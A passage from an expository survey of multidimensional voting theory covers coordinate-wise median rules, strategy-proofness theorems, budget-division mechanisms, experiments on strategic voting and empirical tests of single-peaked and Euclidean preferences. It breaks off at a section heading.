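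A rival to the mean gets the votes of the people on its side of the perpendicular bisector between the two positions, and the mean is on the other side. Under this condition, any straight cut through the mean leaves at least 1/e of the voters, or about 36.8 per cent, on each side, so no rival can get more than about 63.2 per cent. If many voters are spread evenly over a triangle, the highest possible share is 5/9, or about 56 per cent, which is enough to beat the mean under simple majority rule but not under a 64 per cent rule.

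The condition rules out an electorate split into separate clusters. If the voters form three equal clusters around (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the mean is near (1.33, 1.33), and about two thirds of them prefer (2, 2) to the mean. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the group will ever choose the mean. If the status quo is some other point, the mean may not get 64 per cent of the vote against it.

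### One dimension at a time

Another response to McKelvey's theorem is to restrict what can be put to a vote. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considers committees that vote on one dimension at a time. Suppose the three residents first decide how far east the clinic should be and then how far north. Their preferences are single-peaked on each dimension, so Black's theorem applies. The peaks are 0, 4 and 0 for east and 0, 0 and 4 for north, so the clinic goes to (0, 0).

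This point is the coordinate-wise median. It is stable only if nobody may propose changing both coordinates at once, because (2, 2) would beat it. But a clerk can compute it directly from the residents' reported peaks, and this rule is strategy-proof.

To see this, let a voter's peak be (p_1, p_2) and the outcome (x_1, x_2). She wants to minimise

(p_1 − x_1)² + (p_2 − x_2)².

The voter's report on the first dimension affects only x_1, and her report on the second affects only x_2. The median rule is strategy-proof on each dimension, so whatever the others report, reporting p_1 brings x_1 as close to p_1 as she can get it, and reporting p_2 does the same for x_2. Reporting honestly therefore minimises both terms and so their sum. The argument also holds for any number of dimensions, with phantom votes on any of them, and for voters who care more about one dimension than another.

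Groups can still manipulate the outcome, which they can't do on a line. If the residents at (4, 0) and (0, 4) both report (2, 2), the outcome moves from (0, 0) to (2, 2), which both prefer. In two or more dimensions, no rule can prevent this unless it is a dictatorship or never selects some points.

*Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness* (Peleg and Sudhölter, 1999) proves that a weaker form of protection remains when the options form a grid. Honest reporting is coalition-proof, which means that no group has a profitable agreement that its own members would keep. In the example, if the resident at (0, 4) reports (2, 2) as agreed, the resident at (4, 0) can break the agreement and report honestly, which moves the outcome to (2, 0), 2 kilometres from her home instead of 2.83.

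### The outcome depends on the axes

The clerk can choose axes other than west to east and south to north. If she turns her axes by 45 degrees, she can describe each home by x + y and x − y. The three residents' values are 0, 4 and 4 for x + y, and 0, 4 and −4 for x − y. The medians are 4 and 0, which puts the clinic at (2, 2) instead of (0, 0). If she turns the original axes by 30 degrees, the clinic is at about (1.7, 1).

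Each of these rules is strategy-proof for Euclidean preferences, because squared distance is the sum of the squared differences along any two perpendicular axes. Whoever chooses the axes can still influence the outcome, even though no voter can gain by misreporting. The axes must be fixed before voters report their preferences, for the same reason that phantom votes must be.

When the options have natural dimensions, there are two arguments for keeping them. The median along rotated axes is no longer strategy-proof if voters give the dimensions different weights, for instance because one resident has trouble with hills to the north. Separate medians along the natural dimensions also don't require comparing units, whereas a distance that combines a tax rate with a school-leaving age depends on how many percentage points count as much as a year.

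Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Coordinate-wise Median*, work out how much a group can lose by using the rule. They measure the loss by the total distance from the voters' peaks to the outcome. The point that minimises this total is the geometric median, but voters can manipulate a rule that selects it. For an odd number n of voters, the total distance under the coordinate-wise median is at most

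√2 × √(n² + 1)/(n + 1)

times the minimum. This is about 1.12 for three voters and approaches 1.41 as n grows. The worst case with three voters has peaks at (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The rule selects (0, 0), with a total distance of 5, whereas the total from (0, 1) would be only 4.47. Goel and Hann-Caruthers also prove that no other anonymous, strategy-proof rule without an element of chance has a better worst case.

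### Efficient in two dimensions but not in three

With an odd number of voters, the coordinate-wise median in the plane is always Pareto efficient. A majority of voters have peaks at the median or to the west of it, and a majority have peaks at the median or to the south. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so some voter's peak lies in the quadrant southwest of the median, boundaries included. The same argument applies to the other three quadrants. Any move away from the median therefore makes a voter with a peak in the opposite quadrant worse off.

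In three dimensions, this argument would require a voter who belongs to three majorities at once, and such a voter may not exist. Suppose three voters have their peaks at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). On each dimension two of the three want 0, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), at a distance of 1 from every peak. All three voters would prefer (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is about 0.82 from each peak.

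In *Efficient and Strategy-Proof Voting Rules*, Nehring and Puppe consider three voters who decide each of three yes-or-no issues by majority. If every combination of suitably single-peaked rankings is equally likely, the probability of an inefficient outcome is 1 in 18,432. They also prove that any option everyone prefers to the outcome must differ from it in at least three dimensions, so the group would have to renegotiate several issues together to find it.

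Phantom votes can cause inefficiency even in the plane. Suppose three voters have their peaks at (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4), and the rule takes the lowest report on each dimension. On a line this rule is efficient, but here it selects (0, 0), and all three voters prefer (2, 2).

### Which rules are strategy-proof

Moulin's theorem has several counterparts in more than one dimension. They differ in which preferences voters may have and in which conditions the rule must satisfy besides strategy-proofness.

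Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush proved the first one for Euclidean preferences in the plane, in *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* (1984). Hans Peters, Hans van der Stel and Ton Storcken later replaced Kim and Roush's requirement of continuity, which means that small changes in the reports never make the outcome jump. Goel and Hann-Caruthers state the results together for an odd number n of voters. For an anonymous rule, each of the following holds if and only if the rule takes medians along some pair of perpendicular axes, with the stated number of phantom votes on each:

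- The rule is strategy-proof and continuous: n + 1 phantom votes (Kim and Roush).
- The rule is strategy-proof and unanimous: n − 1 phantom votes (Peters, van der Stel and Storcken).
- The rule is strategy-proof and Pareto efficient: no phantom votes (Peters, van der Stel and Storcken).

The first two numbers are the same as on a line, but the third differs because efficiency on a line still allows n − 1 phantom votes. Continuity matters in the first result because a strategy-proof rule may have gaps between its outcomes, as it may for symmetric preferences on a line. Peters, van der Stel and Storcken prove in *Range convexity, continuity, and strategy-proofness of voting schemes* (1993) that a strategy-proof rule is continuous exactly when the set of points it can select is convex, meaning that the set contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A unanimous rule meets this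 condition because it can select every point in the plane.

Kim Border and James Jordan studied a larger set of preferences than the Euclidean ones in 1983. Their voters judge a point in m-dimensional space by a weighted sum of its squared distances from their peak on each dimension, and the weights can differ from voter to voter. Border and Jordan proved that a unanimous rule is strategy-proof if and only if it decides each dimension separately by a strategy-proof rule of Moulin's kind, which may differ from one dimension to the next. Because voters can weight the dimensions differently, the rule can't use rotated axes, as it can when preferences are Euclidean.

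Border and Jordan also claimed that only dictatorships are both strategy-proof and efficient in two or more dimensions. Nehring and Puppe point out that this is true in three or more dimensions but false in the plane, where the coordinate-wise median is a counterexample. Their proof is correct for two voters but does not extend to larger groups.

In 1993 Salvador Barberà, Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti dropped the assumption that preferences depend on distance. Their options form a grid, such as all combinations of whole-number amounts for several purposes. A voter only has to prefer y to z whenever, on every dimension, y lies between her peak and z or is level with one of them. They proved that a rule that can select every point of the grid is strategy-proof if and only if it is a generalised median voter scheme.

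Such a scheme specifies, for each dimension and each value on it, which groups of voters are strong enough to keep the outcome at or below that value. A group that gains members stays strong enough, and a group that can keep the outcome at or below 3 can also keep it at or below 4. On each dimension, the scheme selects the lowest value at which the voters who prefer that value or a lower one form a strong enough group. If only the size of a group matters, this is again a median with phantom votes.

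For preferences of this kind, Nehring and Puppe prove that the ordinary coordinate-wise median with an odd number of voters is the only anonymous rule that is both strategy-proof and efficient on a two-dimensional grid.

### Why a fixed budget breaks the method

All these results allow the dimensions to vary independently, but the shares of a fixed budget cannot. Suppose three voters divide 100 per cent of a budget among three projects:

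| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| Voter B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Voter C | 10 | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| Median | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |

The medians add up to 120 per cent, so the group can't afford them. With the peaks (80, 10, 10), (10, 80, 10) and (10, 10, 80), the medians would add up to only 30 per cent.

The obvious fix is to scale the medians so that they add up to 100. Researchers call this rule the normalised median and have tested it in the laboratory. In the table, it would give each project 33.3 per cent. But scaling makes each project's share depend on voters' reports about the other projects. If voter A misreports her peak as (50, 50, 0), the medians become 40, 50 and 40, and the scaled shares are about 30.8, 38.5 and 30.8. These are closer to her true peak than equal shares are, so the normalised median is not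 strategy-proof.

Alternatively, the group can take the medians for projects 1 and 2 and give whatever is left to project 3. The two medians never add up to more than 100. A majority wants at least the median share for project 1, and a majority wants at least the median share for project 2, so some voter wants both, and her own budget adds up to 100.

Nehring and Puppe show that the method is also strategy-proof if voters value money left for the third project at a constant rate and money for the other two at a diminishing rate. It isn't strategy-proof if voters prefer budgets that are closer to their peak in straight-line distance. Suppose a voter wants (20, 40, 40) and the others want (50, 20, 30) and (50, 50, 0). If she is honest, the outcome is (50, 40, 10). If she asks for only 25 per cent for project 2, the outcome is (50, 25, 25), which is closer to her peak because the shortfall is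 split between two projects.

For such voters, other axes work better. The possible budgets for three projects form a triangle in a plane, in which the share of project 1 and the difference between the shares of projects 2 and 3 are perpendicular axes. Choosing the median of the voters' peaks on each axis is strategy-proof. With an odd number of voters, the outcome is also efficient, so it lies in the convex hull of the peaks and is an affordable budget. However, the rule treats the projects differently. With the peaks (80, 10, 10), (10, 80, 10) and (10, 10, 80), project 1 gets 10 per cent and the other two get 45 per cent each.

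With four projects, funding three at their medians and giving the fourth the remainder no longer guarantees that spending stays within the budget. If three voters want (50, 50, 0, 0), (50, 0, 50, 0) and (0, 50, 50, 0), the medians for the first three projects are 50 per cent each, which adds up to 150 per cent. Nehring and Puppe prove that, for the preferences they consider, every strategy-proof and efficient rule for four or more projects gives one voter nearly dictatorial power.

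Separate decisions can contradict one another. Nehring and Puppe show in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice* that deciding every issue by majority always produces a possible outcome if and only if the options form a median space, in which for any three options there is an option that lies between each pair of them. Lines, trees and complete grids are median spaces. The set of budgets for three projects is also one if we describe each budget by two of its shares, but the corresponding set for four projects is not.

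### How many dimensions are enough

If a line is too restrictive to represent an electorate's preferences, we can try a plane or a space with more dimensions. Anna Bogomolnaia and Jean-François Laslier showed in 2007 that every profile with n voters and m options is Euclidean in d dimensions if d is at least the smaller of n and m − 1.

Elkind and colleagues give the construction for n dimensions. Each voter has her own dimension, on which her first choice is at −1, her second at −2, and so on. She is at a very large number M on that dimension and at 0 on all the others. Because M is so large, the differences on her own dimension outweigh all the rest, so the nearer of two options is always the one she prefers. For m − 1 dimensions, we can put the options at the corners of a triangle, a tetrahedron or its higher-dimensional counterpart. Every ranking of the corners by distance then occurs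 somewhere inside.

Any voters' rankings of three options can be represented in the plane, including Condorcet's original cycle. Bogomolnaia and Laslier proved that, with n voters and m options, some profiles need at least the smaller of n − 1 and m − 1 dimensions. For example, the plane cannot represent four voters who rank four options in the orders abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc.

The two bounds differ by one when there are fewer voters than options. Bulteau and Chen (2022), in *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences*, settled the question for the plane. Every profile fits if it has at most two voters, at most three options, or three voters and up to seven options. For the three-voter case, a computer found positions for each of 12,693,241 profiles by placing the voters at random and then fitting in the options one by one. With three voters and eight options, some profiles need a third dimension.

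A Euclidean model with enough dimensions fits any set of rankings, so we learn nothing about the voters from its fit. The same is true of looser versions of single-peakedness. Suppose a voter only has to prefer y to z when y lies between her peak and z on each of d axes. Elkind and colleagues prove that suitable axes then exist for every profile with up to 4 options when d = 2, and up to 16 when d = 3.

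A computer can quickly test whether a given profile is Euclidean on a line, but the test is much harder in two or more dimensions. Dominik Peters (2016) proved in *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* that for any fixed number of dimensions above one, the problem is at least as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Some profiles are Euclidean only if the positions have coordinates with exponentially many digits, so even writing the positions down would take too long.

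### Other ways to measure distance

Once the scale is fixed, there is only one natural way to measure distance on a line, but there are several in the plane. Suppose a voter at (0, 0) chooses between (3, 3) and (0, 5). If she measures in a straight line, she prefers (3, 3), which is 4.24 away, to (0, 5), which is 5 away. If she uses city-block distance, which adds up the differences on the two dimensions, (3, 3) is 6 away and she prefers (0, 5). Elkind and colleagues suggest that city-block distance may suit politics better when the dimensions are independent issues. A pessimistic voter might measure distance only on the issue where she disagrees most with a candidate.

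The choice of distance measure can determine whether a majority cycle exists. Under city-block distance, the residents at (4, 0) and (0, 4) are indifferent between (2, 2) and (0, 0), because each lives 4 kilometres from both sites. The clinic at (0, 0) no longer loses to (2, 2) or any other site.

If an odd number of voters in the plane use city-block distance, no rival can win a majority against the coordinate-wise median. Suppose the rival is *d* kilometres east of the median and at most *d* kilometres north or south of it. More than half of the voters have peaks at or west of the median on the east-west dimension. Compared with the median, the rival is *d* kilometres further from their peaks on that dimension and at most *d* kilometres closer on the other, so none of them prefers it. The same argument covers rivals in other directions.

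This guarantee fails in three dimensions. Suppose five voters have their peaks at (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), but the first three voters prefer (1, 1, 1), because it is at distance 1 from each of their peaks and the median is at distance 2.

The measure of distance also determines the axes along which the coordinate-wise median is strategy-proof. *Generalized median solutions, strategy-proofness and strictly convex norms* (1993), by Peters, van der Stel and Storcken, studies voters who all use the same measure. The paper requires that the points within a given distance form a region without flat edges. In the plane, an anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof rule exists only for an odd number of voters, and it must be the coordinate-wise median along axes perpendicular in the sense of that measure. In more than two dimensions,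 whether any such rule exists depends on the measure, and for straight-line distance there is none.

The choice of distance measure matters much less if the number of dimensions is unlimited. *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms* (Zeitlin and Coupette, 2025) proves that Bogomolnaia and Laslier's upper bound holds for every p-norm, a measure that raises the differences along each dimension to the power p, adds them up and takes the pth root. City-block distance is the case p = 1 and straight-line distance the case p = 2. With enough dimensions, the same rankings fit all of these measures, so one cannot tell from the rankings which measure the voters use.

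## Experiments on median and averaging rules

In a laboratory, experimenters can see how far each vote departs from the voter's true preferences because they assign those preferences. They give each participant a peak and pay her more the closer the group's decision comes to it, so they know which report would be honest and which would earn her the most. Since the preferences are assigned, these experiments can show how people vote when their preferences are single-peaked, but not whether people's own preferences are single-peaked.

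### Averaging on a line

Under the averaging rule, theory predicts that almost everyone will vote for one end of the scale or the other. De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, tested this with 168 students in Milan, in sessions of 21. Each participant had a position from 0 to 20 and voted for a number in that range. The outcome was the average of the 21 votes, and participants earned 20 points minus the distance between the outcome and their position. The average represents the compromise that parties reach in a parliament elected by proportional representation, and only two parties remain if everyone votes for 0 or 20.

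In equilibrium, participants with positions below 10 vote 0 and those with positions above 10 vote 20. When participants knew that each position occurred once, 44.4 per cent of the votes matched this prediction exactly and 8.9 per cent were exactly honest. These figures leave out positions 0, 10 and 20, where the honest vote is also the strategic one. The results were similar when participants did not know how the positions were distributed. Strategic votes became more common as participants gained experience and learned the outcomes of earlier rounds.

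Participants near the ends of the scale cast the predicted vote 58 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for those near the centre. A likely reason is that someone near the centre cannot be sure which side of her the average will fall on, so she doesn't know which way to exaggerate. The size of the possible gain cannot explain the difference, because a participant at 9 who votes 0 instead of 9 lowers the average by about 0.4, whereas a participant at 1 who votes 0 lowers it by only 0.05.

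Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, ran an experiment on averaging as a way to choose the quantity of a public good, because theoretical models disagreed about how much voters would exaggerate. Block's 2014 doctoral thesis compared averaging with the median rule on a line. According to Puppe and Rollmann, participants in both experiments voted strategically under averaging. Block also found that under the median rule, many voters who could not affect the outcome misreported their peaks.

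### Discarding the extreme votes

Figure skating competitions have discarded the highest and lowest scores before taking the average, which should make it harder for a single judge to manipulate the result. With five voters, discarding one vote at each end gives the Olympic mean, and discarding two leaves only the median. *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) shows that voters still have a reason to exaggerate unless only the median is left.

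Our five voters have peaks at 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90. If they all vote honestly, the Olympic mean drops 10 and 90 and averages 20, 30 and 70, which gives 40. The voter at 30 can lower the result to 33.3 by reporting 0, because the votes that count are then 10, 20 and 70. In equilibrium, the three voters with the lowest peaks report 0 and the other two report 100. One 0 and one 100 are dropped, and the average of the remaining 0, 0 and 100 is also 33.3.

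The equilibrium outcome is 40 under ordinary averaging, 33.3 under the Olympic mean and 30 under the median rule. Louis and colleagues prove that, for any set of peaks, discarding more votes never moves the equilibrium outcome away from the median peak or towards the middle of the scale. Their definition of equilibrium requires that no group of voters can gain by changing their votes together. Without this condition, any outcome could be an equilibrium under the Olympic mean, as under the median rule.

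In one experiment, 135 students in Cyprus voted in groups of five on a number from 1 to 100. A participant earned 100 points minus the distance from her peak to the outcome. Everybody knew all five peaks. For at least 20 seconds in each round, participants could revise their votes while watching the others' votes and the resulting payoffs. The groups changed after every round, and nearly all participants played 80 rounds under the same rule.

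| Average distance | Averaging | Olympic mean | Median rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the outcome to the predicted equilibrium | 4.6 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| From the outcome to the median peak | 17.0 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| From the outcome to the middle of the scale | 15.6 | 20.3 | 31.1 |
| From the median voter's vote to her peak | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| From the two outermost voters' votes to their peaks | 18.7 | 16.8 | 18.6 |
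| From the other two voters' votes to their peaks | 22.5 | 23.6 | 10.4 |

As predicted, discarding votes moved the outcome towards the median peak and away from the middle of the scale. Louis and colleagues chose peaks for which the rules' predicted outcomes differ, so the differences would be smaller with randomly drawn peaks. Under averaging and the Olympic mean, a mixture with a weight of 77 per cent on the strategic prediction and 23 per cent on the honest one best described the outcomes.

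Under the median rule, the median voter was almost always close to honest, but the outermost voters misreported about as much as under averaging. Their misreports did little harm because the reports mostly stayed on the same side of the median as the voters' true positions.

### Three projects and a scaled median

Puppe and Rollmann compared averaging with a median-based rule when groups of five had to divide 100 units of money among three projects. Twelve groups used averaging and twelve used the normalised median, which scales the median reports for the projects so that they add up to 100. Here is one of the four sets of peaks in the experiment:

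| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Voter 2 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| Voter 3 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| Voter 4 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Voter 5 | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Normalised median | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 |

The medians add up to 80, so the rule multiplies each by 100/80. Voter 1 can exploit this by reporting (35, 35, 30). The medians are then 10, 10 and 30, and doubling them gives (20, 20, 60), which is her peak.

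In a second set of peaks, one voter could also get her peak by misreporting. In the other two sets, one voter's peak was the median for every project, so the medians needed no scaling and honest voting was a Nash equilibrium. Puppe and Rollmann chose all four sets so that the most plausible equilibrium would lead groups to the same decision under both rules.

The 120 participants were mostly students in Karlsruhe. Each group played with three of the four sets of peaks, for five rounds in which the members knew only their own peaks and three in which they knew everyone's. After each round they learned the outcome, but not how the others had voted. A participant earned 2 euros if the outcome was exactly her peak. Otherwise, her payment fell with the amount of money that would have to be moved between projects to turn the outcome into her peak.

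Only 5.7 per cent of votes under averaging were honest, excluding one role in which honesty was the equilibrium strategy. In the rounds where voters did not know the others' peaks, the share of honest votes fell from 21 per cent in the first round to 2 per cent in the fifth. About 36 per cent of all votes matched the predicted equilibrium exactly, and 49 per cent came within 10 per cent of it.

Participants did worse when the best vote was hard to find. In one set of peaks, a voter wanted to divide the money (30, 15, 55), but her equilibrium vote gave everything to project 1, because the other votes left that project with too little. With these peaks, only 11 per cent of the votes matched the equilibrium. Still, 28 per cent were best replies to the others' votes in the previous round, so some participants voted strategically without working out the equilibrium.

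Karine Van der Straeten and colleagues found a similar limit in 2010, in an experiment on elections with single-peaked preferences. Participants voted strategically under plurality rule and under approval voting, which lets voters support any number of candidates. In two-round elections, where the best vote is harder to work out, they relied on rules of thumb. Under the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates and votes for eliminated candidates transfer to others, they mostly voted honestly.

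Under the normalised median, only 19 per cent of the votes were honest, but 60 per cent were best replies to honest votes from the other four voters. The 60 per cent is weak evidence of strategic skill, because a voter who cannot affect the outcome has many best replies. Under the ordinary median rule on a line, our voter at 90 could report anything from 30 to 100, so a random number would be a best reply about 70 per cent of the time. Some participants could have exploited the scaling as voter 1 could in the example, but none managed to.

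The groups' decisions differed between the rules:

| | Averaging, own peak known | Averaging, all peaks known | Normalised median, own peak known | Normalised median, all peaks known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome is the one honest votes would give | 0% | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| Outcome is the predicted equilibrium | 2% | 4% | 8% | 23% |
| Outcome is Pareto efficient | 73% | 65% | 69% | 89% |
| Average earnings per round | 33 cents | 34 cents | 37 cents | 43 cents |

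The difference in earnings is statistically significant whether or not participants knew the others' peaks, but the difference in efficiency is significant only when they did. Averaging has low efficiency partly because every mistake changes the outcome, whereas a mistake often leaves the median unchanged.

The normalised median's advantage in earnings depends partly on the payment formula. A participant earned 200 cents if the outcome was exactly her peak, but only 105 cents if it differed from her peak by a total of 4 units across the three projects. This favours a rule that often selects somebody's exact peak. The normalised median still did better when measured by the total distance from the outcome to the peaks, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). The result is therefore good evidence for the normalised median with these peaks and payments, but weaker evidence that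 it is generally better for voters.

### A test with payments between participants

The median rule has many equilibria besides the honest one, including inefficient ones. In *Secure implementation experiments*, Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006) investigated whether people are more honest when a mechanism has no such additional equilibria. They compared two strategy-proof mechanisms that combine a decision with payments, but did not test the median rule. Two of the experimenters, Saijo and Yamato (2007), later summarised the results in *セキュア遂行* (Secure Implementation).

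Under the first, called the pivotal mechanism, two people report how much a public project is worth to them, and the project goes ahead unless the total is negative. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the other person's reported loss. The true values in the experiment were −6 and 8, so the project should have gone ahead. Reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy, but 327 of the 625 possible pairs of reports were Nash equilibria, and the project did not go ahead in 165 of these.

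The second mechanism is averaging with payments for two people with single-peaked preferences. Each person pays an amount equal to the other's loss. This mechanism has only one equilibrium.

The participants, in Tokyo and at Purdue University in the United States, saw tables of their possible earnings but not the rules that produced them. They met a new partner in every round. Both members chose a dominant strategy in 146 of 180 pairings under the second mechanism, but in 90 of 180 under the pivotal mechanism.

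Of the other 90 pairs under the pivotal mechanism, 61 were at a Nash equilibrium, and the project failed in only one of them. It failed in all 29 pairs that were not at an equilibrium. Bad equilibria therefore accounted for only one of the 30 failures. Puppe and Rollmann likewise conclude that the inefficient equilibria of the median played no practical role in their experiment. The example in which all five voters report 95 seems to be mainly a theoretical problem.

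However, the two mechanisms differ in their incentives to be honest as well as in their number of equilibria. Under the pivotal mechanism, a false report often does not reduce a participant's earnings, whereas under the second mechanism any report more than one step away from the honest one does. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the additional equilibria from that of the weaker incentive to be honest. This incentive is similarly weak under the median rule.

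### Why people misreport when honesty is safe

Indifference is the best-supported explanation for dishonest reports. In Puppe and Rollmann's experiment, when everyone knew all the peaks, voters in the decisive role under the normalised median were honest 42 per cent of the time, and the others 19 per cent. Louis and colleagues found an even clearer difference between the median voter and the outermost voters. Healy compared several mechanisms for funding public goods and found that only half of the decisions under a strategy-proof mechanism with payments were honest. He notes that participants in such mechanisms tend to choose dishonest reports that would have been best replies to what they had seen before.

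Indifference explains why voters lose nothing by misreporting, but not why they do it. Partially honest voters would report their peaks whenever lying gained them nothing, so Puppe and Rollmann regard their results as evidence against partial honesty. Some participants wrote in a questionnaire that they had misreported to irritate the others. Indifference also does not explain the 40 per cent of votes that were not best replies to honest voting.

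Some of those votes may be due to confusion. Saijo and Yamato cite Kawagoe and Mori's experiment on the pivotal mechanism, in which fewer than 20 per cent of participants reported their true values when they knew only the rules. When they also saw a table of possible earnings, nearly half chose a dominant strategy. A clear presentation therefore helps, but many people still misreport. Honest votes under the normalised median also became rarer in later rounds, although practice should reduce confusion.

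Too little feedback could explain why practice didn't help. Under averaging, every vote changes the outcome, so participants can notice that exaggerating helps them. Under the median rule, someone who misreports without affecting the outcome learns nothing about the risk she took. More information may not be enough, however. Participants in the experiment by Louis and colleagues could watch the effect of every vote as they revised their own, and the outermost voters still ended up almost 19 points from their peaks. They may have seen only that their votes didn't matter. To learn the value of honesty, a voter would have to experience cases where misreporting leads to a worse outcome for her.

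### A vote about real projects

The laboratory results do not carry over easily to votes in which people have their own preferences. In a field experiment in July 2017, Puppe and Rollmann invited 510 students to vote on donations to a bicycle workshop and a campus garden (*Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, 2022). Each of the 30 groups of 17 students divided 100 euros between the two projects. Half of the groups used the average of the votes and half used the median, taking the mean of the two middle votes when the number of voters was even.

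Puppe and Rollmann expected more people to vote under averaging, because each vote is then certain to count. Turnout was 29.0 per cent under averaging and 25.9 per cent under the median rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 15 groups for each rule, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

Averaging guaranteed every voter some influence, but voters had less influence on average than under the median rule. Puppe and Rollmann compared each outcome with what it would have been without a given voter, and found an average difference of 4.48 euros under averaging and 7.90 euros under the median rule. Most voters overestimated their own influence under both rules, so the actual difference can hardly have guided their decision to take part.

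Since the organisers could not know the voters' true peaks, they asked whether people had voted honestly. Only 5 of the 74 voters under averaging and 6 of the 66 under the median rule said they had not. One of the five wanted 85 euros to go to the workshop, expected an outcome of 51 and voted for 100. Others may have exaggerated without admitting it, but the votes also suggest that few did. If many people had voted strategically, the votes should have been more spread out under averaging than under the median rule, but they were not.

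Several differences from the laboratory could account for this. The students voted only once, so they could not learn from earlier rounds, and they earned nothing from the outcome. Laboratory subjects also voted honestly under averaging most often at the start, but even then only about a fifth of their votes were honest. People may also be more reluctant to misreport their preferences about real projects than a peak assigned by an experimenter. If so, the laboratory evidence against partial honesty may not apply to such votes. Most of the students who used averaging seem to have been more honest than partial honesty requires, since they voted honestly even though exaggerating would have brought the outcome closer to what they wanted.

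## Evidence from ballots, surveys and public budgets

In the experiments, the experimenters assigned people single-peaked preferences. The rankings people form for themselves hardly ever meet the condition exactly. Majority cycles among parties and candidates are nevertheless very rare, so Black's conclusion seems to hold even though his assumption fails, at least when there are only a few options.

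### Looking for an axis

Ranked ballots usually come without an axis, so a researcher must look for one. She can build it from the outside in. Any option that some voter ranks last must go at an end, so if three or more different options come last across the ballots, there is no axis. Otherwise she places the last-ranked options, removes them from every ballot and looks at which options now come last. Sometimes a ballot also determines the side an option must go on. If a voter likes x least of the remaining options but prefers the option at the left end to x, then x must go on the right, because it would form a valley next to that option. The search fails when more than two options need the two outermost free places, or when two ballots require the same option to be on opposite sides. Elkind and colleagues give a version of this test whose running time grows only in proportion to the number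 of rankings and options.

A large electorate is almost certain not to be perfectly single-peaked. Suppose one voter in a thousand submits a ranking that does not fit the axis, through carelessness or a personal grudge. The chance that 5,000 ballots contain no such ranking is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7 per cent. Researchers therefore learn little from a yes-or-no test of a large election, and instead measure how far a profile is from being single-peaked by counting how many voters or options they would have to remove. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) also considers removing a few options from each ballot separately, since a voter's friendship with one candidate may have nothing to do with the axis.

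These distances should be judged against the number of options. With three options, it is never necessary to remove more than a third of the voters, because at least one option comes last on no more than a third of the ballots and can be placed in the middle of the axis. With nine options, only 256 of the 362,880 possible rankings fit a given axis, so a single slip far down the ballot can mean that a voter has to be removed.

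### How real rankings do on the test

Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, drew 6,000 samples of 30 rankings of 15 options from sports results, music charts and quality-of-life indicators. Only 79 samples, or 1.3 per cent, were single-peaked, and 77 of those were weekly rankings of the same fighters, which barely change from week to week. In half of the samples, up to 23 of the 30 rankings had to be removed to make the rest single-peaked. Removing options instead worked slightly better, but removing four of the 15 was enough in only about 15 per cent of the samples.

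Most of these "voters" are weeks, races or statistics, so the results are better evidence about rankings in general than about electorates. The studies of human voters that Boehmer and Schaar cite also give little support to single-peakedness. Of the elections with three or four options constructed from Netflix film ratings, 0.03 per cent were single-peaked. In two constituencies in the 2002 Irish general election, each with nine candidates and more than 10,000 ballots, more than 95 per cent of the voters would have to be removed to make the remaining ballots single-peaked. Adding a second axis made the Irish ballots fit much better.

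Euclidean preferences in the plane do not fit much better. In 2023 Bruno Escoffier, Olivier Spanjaard and Magdaléna Tydrichová tested the complete rankings in PrefLib, a public collection of preference data, and showed that at least 91.5 per cent of the elections do not fit. They looked for groups of four options that rule out a fit. Four options placed anywhere in the plane can produce at most 18 of their 24 possible rankings, so an election does not fit if its voters hold 19 or more of them.

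Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues (2026), in *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences*, settled most of the remaining cases. Of 7,743 elections, 7,300 do not fit the plane, 383 do, and 60 are still unresolved. A pattern with three voters and eight options ruled out 6,914 of the elections. It has a central option and, for every non-empty group of the three voters, another option that everyone in that group, and no one else, prefers to the central one. If the pattern fit the plane, the options each voter prefers to the central one would lie inside the circle that is centred on her and passes through the central option. Each of the seven other options would then need its own region inside at least one circle. But three circles through a common point divide the plane into at most seven regions, and one of these is outside all three circles, so there are at most six regions for the seven options.

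Most of the 383 elections that fit have so few voters or options that they were bound to fit. On the other hand, almost two thirds of the 7,743 elections come from two collections of sports rankings, which there is no reason to expect to follow a left-right order.

An exact fit may also be too strict a test if the model is nearly right. In *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (2022), Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre derive lower bounds on the error. They fit a Euclidean model to a group of voters, add a voter whose ranking is random, and count how many swaps of neighbouring options separate her ranking from the nearest one the model allows. With four options in the plane, the model excludes at least 6 of the 24 rankings, so the expected error is at least a quarter of a swap. On a line, the model allows at most 7 rankings, so the expected error is at least 17/24 of a swap. Their general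 bounds show that the error can stay large unless the number of dimensions is a substantial fraction of the number of voters or options. But real voters' rankings are not random, so these bounds do not measure the error in any actual election.

### Three votes on the same day

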